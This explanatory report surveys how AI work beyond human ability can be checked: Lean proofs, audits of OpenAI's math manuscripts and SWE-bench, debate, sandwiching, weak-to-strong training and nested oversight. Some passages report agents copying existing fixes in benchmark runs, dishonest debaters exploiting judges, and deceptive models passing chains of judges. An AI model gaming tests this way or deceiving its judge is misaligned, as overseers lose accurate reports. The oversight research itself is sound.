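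FrontierMath is the clearest 2026 case of an AI reviewer improving on a standard that experts had set. Before the correction, a judge's correct verdict could have lowered its agreement with the answer key. Epoch's people could still confirm the errors, so the case is evidence that AI review helps when checking takes effort, but it leaves open whether AI review works when people can't check at all. Any mistake shared by the reviewing model and the mathematicians would still be in the benchmark.

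Epoch AI has since added a test that needs no answer key. In its FrontierMath Erdős evaluations, models attempt open problems, and the standard is a proof that a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. By 29 October 2026, Epoch listed 17 of the problems as solved, counting solutions by people as well as by models.

### Formal proof

Lean, the usual tool for such proofs, is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a theorem and its proof. A program then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Because this check is rule-based, it works just as well on a proof that no human can follow.

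In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, which supports the premise that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

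But Lean checks the proof of whatever statement it receives, and the statement may not say what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, holds that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here are two attempts to write its conclusion in slightly simplified Lean notation:

```
∃ p q, Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ p + q = n
∃ p q, Prime p ∧ Prime q → p + q = n
```

The upper line means that there are two primes that add up to n. The lower line has an "if … then" arrow in place of the second "and", so it means that there are two numbers which, *if* both are prime, add up to n. This is true for every n, because we can choose 4 and 4, which aren't prime and so don't have to add up to n. Lean would accept a very short proof of the lower line, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

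Lean can also accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended result if a definition is wrong or an added axiom assumes the difficult part. A judge agent could help by having Lean list the axioms that a proof relies on, testing the definitions on small examples and comparing the formal statement with the original problem. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so a person would have a better chance of checking the judge's work.

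### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the 6 October release of manuscripts produced by the same unreleased model as the Navier–Stokes result. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and OpenAI published the results it considered significant.

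Formal checking did not keep up with the volume of results. OpenAI published ten results in August, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In the October release, about 42% of the main results have one, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. For the rest, the standard is still a mathematician's reading of the argument.

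That standard mattered within 24 hours, when OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

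Nobody has checked all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't establish an error rate of 0.4%. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven of them relevant and found only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly including serious ones, and worries most about the proofs without Lean verification.

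Even specialists can find the manuscripts hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The article's writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release and got the answer that at least one high-profile result was "a serious hallucination". Such a verdict helps settle whether the result is right only if it identifies a false step that an expert can inspect.

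### When the proof and the claim come apart

Even a complete Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper that people read. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A mathematician who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof would therefore have relied on an argument that Lean had not checked.

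The dispute over OpenAI's next announcement is about the statement itself. On 26 October, the company said that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underpins particle physics. Proving existence is one part of another million-dollar prize problem. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. The committee at first published none of it, but later released the Lean code with an assessment.

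*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes this form unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI and gives one critic's opinion. But checking the proof in Lean can't settle this objection, because every step of the code could be valid and the result still weaker than the one announced. Experts can examine the objection by comparing the formal statement with the official description, without reading 1,147 pages.

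A result can also be stronger than announced. In December, independent researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs about circuit complexity settles a harder problem than the one the model had been given. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that Lean played an important part in that work. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people had to recognise this theorem's significance.

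### Running the program

Most of what agents produce can't be checked with a mathematical proof, but much of it is software, which a judge can run. Running a program shows what it does with particular inputs, even if the tester couldn't have written it. Whether that behaviour is judged correct depends on the tests, which people usually write.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). According to a summary by Useful Machines, 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, and some tests rejected programs that worked. If no honest solution could pass any of these 82 problems, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached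 80.9%.

A model could still score higher if it had seen the projects' own fixes in training, since those fixes pass even badly written tests. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mean that the model remembers more of these fixes. The share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably well below 59.4%, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have faults.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. By July it had audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement.

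Tests also can't show how an agent arrived at its solution. The software company Cursor built an agent to audit trajectories from SWE-Bench Pro. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the auditing agent found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked these sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

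The auditing agent had found something that the tests missed, but its figure doesn't measure how much retrieval raised the score. The runs with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of the original score, while blocking retrieval lowered it by only 14. The model must have been able to solve at least half of those tasks without looking up the answer. Cursor needed the second experiment to find this out, because a trajectory in which an agent copies a fix doesn't show what it would have done otherwise.

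Running code can sometimes provide a standard that people could not have met themselves. Suppose an agent writes a very fast route planner using a method its developers don't understand. They can write a slow program that tries every route, run both programs on thousands of small maps and compare the answers. If any answers differ, at least one program has an error. If they all match, that is good evidence that the fast program works on small maps, but it could still fail on large ones, where the slow program would never finish.

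### Research that no program can grade

Much research can't be checked against a formal statement or a test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model use. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect a shift in the data that a tabular model receives. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

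AI reviewers had read the papers first. One was a subagent that saw only the finished document and a review form, which makes it an LLM judge. In fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews also contained many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious:

| Paper | Human expert's criticism | The subagent's final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Apparently hand-picked main traits | Hand-picked traits that made the test as easy as possible |
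| Personas | A possibly circular measure | A word list that might measure the topic instead of wordiness |
| Data change | A few failed signals presented as proof that none can work | Six failed statistics, which can't rule out an advantage |
| Data change | Little that earlier work hadn't already achieved | A result that largely confirms what people already believed |

The AI reviewer caught much of what the experts caught, but it was worse at showing which faults mattered. It listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although the experts' criticisms called for different data and experiments.

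Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that judging AI research is easier than doing it, but acknowledge that they can't tell how accurate the reviewers were, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same two verdicts. The specific criticisms are better evidence because they matched faults that the experts described independently, but a reviewer that raises enough objections will match some of those faults anyway. Not every AI reviewer rejected everything. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool that the agents also consulted, was too lenient and recommended accepting early drafts.

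A fairer test would mix good papers with bad ones, but then someone has to decide which are good. Conference decisions are a poor guide. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The original authors know their questions far better than an ordinary reviewer, but they knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Grading in this depth also takes experts days, so the study covers only two papers.

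### Later outcomes

Later real-world outcomes can sometimes serve as the standard, such as whether a bridge carries its load or a forecast comes true. People can score an agent's forecasts this way without being better forecasters than the agent, so this standard can also work beyond human ability.

Judging by outcomes requires many cases, though. Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators how likely it was that the agents' work would earn at least a weak acceptance. The median answer was 30%. Both papers failed, but failure was the more likely result whether the true chance was 30% or 5%, so the outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better. Outcomes also depend on both luck and the quality of the decision, and they don't show what would have happened after a different decision. They may also come too late for a judge that has to decide today whether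 an agent may deploy its code.

### Consistency between answers

A developer can look for contradictions without knowing any correct answers. If a judge gives different verdicts on the same yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. When a share d of such pairs differ, the judge's overall error rate is therefore at least:

error rate ≥ d / 2

A judge's inconsistency shows only its minimum error rate, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent. In Im's study, this minimum was 0.9% for the GPT-4.1 mini judge, but the judge disagreed with the benchmark's program far more often.

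Comparing different kinds of output can be more informative than asking the same question twice. Hansen's team found a contradiction between the Lean code and the paper. Mathematicians then knew where to look, although the contradiction alone did not show which was right.

### Planted errors

A tester can also plant errors in correct work and count how many the judge finds, as Mohammadi did with scripted customer-service runs. Planted errors can help estimate how many real ones remain. If a judge catches 80% of the planted errors and also reports 40 real ones that people confirm, there may be about 50 real errors, 10 of them undetected. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the judge catches only half of the real ones, there are 80 and it has missed 40. People tend to plant errors they can imagine, so the estimate becomes less reliable the more an agent's mistakes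 differ from human ones.

Testers can use formal proof to plant errors in work beyond human ability. A tester could take a written proof whose every step corresponds to verified Lean code and change one step so that the argument no longer holds. Lean would confirm that the altered step fails, and the tester could then ask a judge without access to Lean to distinguish sound proofs from broken ones. The tester would know the right answers even if no mathematician could follow the proofs. A high score would be evidence only about mathematics, because a judge that can find a broken step in a proof may not be able to find a bad assumption in a ten-year business plan.

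## Can a weaker judge assess a stronger agent?

Researchers can study this question before agents outperform every expert. They choose a judge that knows less, or can do less, than the system it judges, and compare its verdicts with answers that experts already know. Methods meant to help such a judge are called scalable oversight. The best-known experiments use people or LLM judges, not judge agents, to assess language models that answer questions.

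### Experts who only check at the end

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of experiment in 2021 and called it "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. In her example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model. They can question, prompt or train it however they like, but they can't ask a clinician or read the medical literature. Once they are confident that the advice is reliable, clinicians check whether it is.

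Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with an Anthropic chat model. One group of participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and another answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, while the model received the whole text.

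| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model did better than people alone or the model alone, although the model was often wrong. They got the most out of it by checking its claims. On QuALITY, one participant's most reliable method was to ask the model for a passage that contained the answer and then check that the passage was in the story. On MMLU, participants asked about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other.

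The model's help also made people overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even when their combined vote showed 99% confidence, it was right on only 81% of the questions. If a developer relied on such a group to approve an agent's work, about one in five of its confident approvals would be wrong.

Real oversight would also be harder than this test, because Bowman and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which methods worked. The researchers excluded the best of the five participants in each group, who had outperformed the model without help and so was not a weaker judge.

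### Debate, and why honesty might win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a more structured method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, each trying only to win, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, because an equally capable opponent will expose a lie.

Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 payments, and the judge has time to look up only one payment.

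1. The judge asks both systems for the subtotal of each half of the list, and checks that each system's subtotals add up to its total.
2. Since the totals differ, the systems must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about.
3. The judge repeats this with the chosen half. After ten rounds, the systems disagree about a single payment.
4. The judge looks up that payment and sees which system gave the wrong amount.

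The dishonest system must make an error somewhere, though it can choose where to hide it. The judge needs only ten rounds of simple checks and one lookup, and never adds up the list. *AI safety via debate* generalizes this argument using complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need far more time than the judge has.

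The argument works only if the honest debater can find the lie, which in the example means knowing the right subtotal at every stage. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original theory let the honest side simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

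Debates in ordinary language are also less neatly structured than a sum. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which some step must be wrong, but the honest debater can't find which one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Even if the debate narrows to one decisive step, the judge still has to assess that step correctly.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate on difficult questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset, each with two possible answers. Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. They could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

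The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

| What the judge had | LLM judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
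| The whole story | 93% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Debate brought people close to the accuracy they would probably have reached by reading the story. It also helped the LLM judge considerably, but its accuracy was still 17 points below that of a model that had the text. People could also tell fairly well when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts in which a person was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%.

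Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive. In one method, a model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model selected the one most likely to convince a judge. In debates, more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts, because their ability to defend the right answer improved more than their ability to defend the wrong one. With a single consultant, more persuasive models led to less accurate verdicts.

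It is less clear how much the arguments themselves contributed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that in one of Khan and colleagues' tests the judge did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. The rival debaters had selected the quotations, so their competition may still have helped by bringing the relevant evidence to the judge. Khan and colleagues think that without verified quotations a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

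### When the judge has the same information

A judge that can't see the story lacks information, but a judge of a superhuman system could have all the information and still not understand it. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested debate on nine tasks, only three of which hid an article from the judge. The others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated against itself, and four LLMs of different strengths judged the debates.

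When the judge couldn't see the article, the results resembled Khan and colleagues'. Debate beat both consultancy and answering without help for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But all four judges did even better when they were given the article, so a developer who can show the judge the evidence directly should do that instead of holding a debate.

On the text questions where nothing was hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but it offered little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone:

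| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The evidence that debate helps these two judges is weak. More rounds of argument didn't help, and asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict made no difference or lowered its accuracy.

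The judges' mistakes suggest why. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 about artificial logic problems, the judge itself had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this. In the other 12 debates, which were about common misconceptions, half of the errors involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater had interpreted in its own favour.

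Both studies tested models that developers had already trained to be honest, and only prompted them to debate. The theory predicts honest debaters only after training on the judge's verdicts. Such training could make honest debaters better at explaining flaws and dishonest ones better at exploiting a judge's weaknesses.

### An agent's report is a kind of consultancy

Researchers assign a consultant the answer it argues for, but an agent reporting on its own finished task chooses what to claim. Kenton and colleagues also examined "open" consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer, by selecting the cases where it argued for the answer it would have given itself. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time.

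Judges were about as convinced by the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, so even high accuracy would not show that they could catch its errors. When a second model argued for the opposite answer, judges rejected many more wrong claims but also accepted somewhat fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better than with open consultancy, and for weaker judges it was worse.

For an agent that issues refunds or merges its own code, reducing false positives could be worth rejecting more successful runs. The experiment tested judges on answers to questions, but LLM judges show the same weakness when assessing agent runs, where they often accept confident closing messages as true. One possible remedy is to add an opponent with an incentive to find faults.

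### Can people resist a persuasive debater?

Debate requires people, or judges that people can trust, to choose between the arguments of systems that may be far better at arguing than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were already reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, champion debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance, practise for hours and win bonuses of £1,000.

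These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people reached the right answer, and the AI had no opponent, as it would in a debate. They are closer to consultancy, where Khan and colleagues found that persuasiveness made judges less accurate. This is a reason not to let a capable agent present its work to a human judge unopposed. It doesn't show that debate fails, since the effects of two equally persuasive debaters may largely cancel out.

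Khan and colleagues found that the honest side's advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found no such clear trend on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. The more encouraging result comes from debates in which the judge could rely on verified quotations.

Limiting the length of debates may help protect a weaker judge. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to the speed at which AI systems produce large amounts of information. After coaching, experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Khan and colleagues limited the debates their human judges read to 900 words each. Without such a limit, a dishonest debater could make more claims than a person has time to check. However, an honest debater may need more than 900 words to explain what went wrong in a five-hour run.

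The way an argument is presented can affect a judge's decision even when the evidence stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), models write their arguments from two plans. One fixes the evidence, position and conclusion, and the other controls how the argument connects them, so the style can change without changing the facts.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

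Debate tries to improve the judge's verdicts. Another approach accepts that the verdicts contain errors and asks whether a strong model trained on them can do better than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor.
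2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels.
3. They trained the same large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. This was the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had closed:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student recovers 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a share of one half. A student that copied its supervisor would also score 60, so its share would be zero.

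The students consistently outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks such as classifying sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues suggest that this happens because a strong model can already do much of what the task requires, and training on the labels only has to bring out the relevant abilities. They could raise the share to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions. In the example above, that would mean a score of about 84.

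The method worked poorly on reward modeling, the task most like judging. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and students trained on weak labels for this task remained far below the ceiling. A developer who wants to train a strong judge on the verdicts of weaker people therefore can't count on results as good as those from the language tasks.

Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about superhuman models. A future model may be very good at predicting human errors, which would make it more likely to copy them than GPT-4 was to copy a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also learned from a lot of text in which people perform the tasks well, whereas no text shows people performing at a superhuman level.

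*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, supports part of this. It traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to generalise well, and its confidence in its labels has to roughly match their accuracy. The student must not train on those labels for too long, or it begins to learn their errors. In practice, it would be hard to know when to stop, because the researchers' measure of success needs correct labels. For work that no person can grade, neither the student's true score nor the ceiling can be measured.

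### How the gap between judge and system matters

If a judge can supervise a slightly stronger system, the next question is how quickly its success declines as the system gets further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player beats another:

chance that the judge wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_system − E_judge) / 400))

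The judge wins half the time if the two ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time if the system is rated 400 points higher.

Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating for its skill as a judge and another for its skill at defeating judges. They compared both with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' replies. The slope of the line relating each rating to general ability shows how much extra general ability helps a judge or the system it supervises.

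In one debate experiment, two models argued for three rounds and an LLM judge chose an answer from the transcript. The experiment used 20 questions from each of four sets. On three sets, including TruthfulQA and QuALITY, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. On the fourth, general ability made little difference to either role. The pattern on the first three sets is favourable because judges gain more from general ability than debaters do. It may arise partly because a stronger dishonest debater also faces a stronger honest one.

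Even so, the estimated success rate was poor. According to the fitted lines, the judge's side would succeed in 51.7% of debates when the gap in general ability is 400 points, compared with 50% for guessing. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the ratings of the strongest and weakest models in the experiment differed by only 274 points.

Engels and colleagues studied three other games, which involved finding a hidden opponent, detecting deliberate flaws in code and containing a simulated AI. At the same gap, the estimates were between 9% and 14%, and guessing would almost never succeed in these games. In the coding game, general ability helped the attackers more than the judges, mainly because stronger models were better at making flaws that worked. Judges were no more likely to miss a working flaw if a stronger model had written it.

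### Chains of judges

A developer could avoid a large gap between judge and agent by having a trusted model supervise a slightly stronger one. If that went well, the stronger model would become the trusted judge of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Using more steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed, so each added step is another chance to fail.

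When general ability helps judges and the systems they supervise equally, with one extra point of general ability adding one point to each rating, their formula for a chain of n steps is:

chance of success = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400))^(−n)

Suppose the final system leads the first judge by 800 points in general ability (G) but by only 200 points in the oversight game (D). A judge with the same general ability as the final system would then be 600 points ahead of it in the game, so the game favours judges.

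| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% |

A chain of four steps works much better than one, but with eight, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of making each step easier. Even the best chain here fails almost a third of the time.

If the game favours the system being supervised, using a chain lowers the chance of success. With the same G and a D of 1,000, the system would be 200 points ahead of an equally capable judge. A single step would succeed about 0.3% of the time, and two steps about 0.1%. Smaller gaps don't help enough when a judge tends to lose even to its equals. The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so a longer or shorter chain wouldn't improve them.

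The formula treats the steps as independent. In a real chain, a deceptive model that passed its test would become the next judge and could approve systems with the same fault. Models may also share blind spots, so every judge in the chain could miss the same flaw. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could make the true success rate higher or lower. They leave out the possibility that both debaters cooperate to deceive the judge.

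For judge agents, this suggests that a developer should measure each step separately, with the judge and agent that will take part. People can check the first steps against their own labels. Later steps would need other standards, such as planted errors or, in mathematics, formal proof.

### From questions to long agent tasks

Bowman, Khan, Kenton, Engels and their colleagues did not test judges that use tools to examine the results of long agent tasks. The information gap that made debate useful in Khan and colleagues' experiment may be small for these judges, because a judge agent can open the files and query the database itself. The gap in ability remains, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped little or not at all with that gap.

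But a judge agent that can open every file may lack the time to do so, or may fail to identify the one that matters. A long run can therefore leave it almost as poorly informed as a judge that can't see the story. In *AJ-Bench*, for example, a judge read a whole program but never checked the size of the faulty layer. An opposing debater could have pointed to that layer, and the judge could then have confirmed the fault with a single check.

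Tools could also help when an honest debater identifies a flaw but the judge fails to follow the reasoning, a weakness that Kenton and colleagues observed. In the case of the agent that claimed to have created the missing database tables, one debater says that the tables exist, while the other says that the routine discards its commands because each block begins with a comment. A weak judge might not understand the code well enough to decide, but it could restart the server and list the tables. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on such evidence, and Kenton and colleagues propose tests in which judges can use tools and run code.

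However, many disputes about agents' work have no decisive check. If the debaters disagree about whether a program is easy to maintain, or whether an instruction to move duplicate files meant all the copies, the judge can inspect everything and still be unsure. Ambiguity caused half of the mistakes that Kenton and colleagues examined in questions about common misconceptions, and instructions to agents are often less precise than exam questions. The experiments also offered two answers, one of them right, whereas an agent's result may be partly right or may solve a different problem.

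A sandwiching experiment could test these points. Researchers would take a strong agent's runs on tasks that experts have labelled and give a weaker judge agent access to the final files and systems. They could compare the judge's verdicts when it works alone, when it receives the agent's report, and when two copies of the strong agent debate whether the run succeeded. Each condition should have the same budget for checks, because a debate would otherwise benefit from more computation. Repeating the test with weaker judges would show how the error rate changes as the gap between judge and agent widens. Training the debaters to win would show whether the honest side keeps its advantage.
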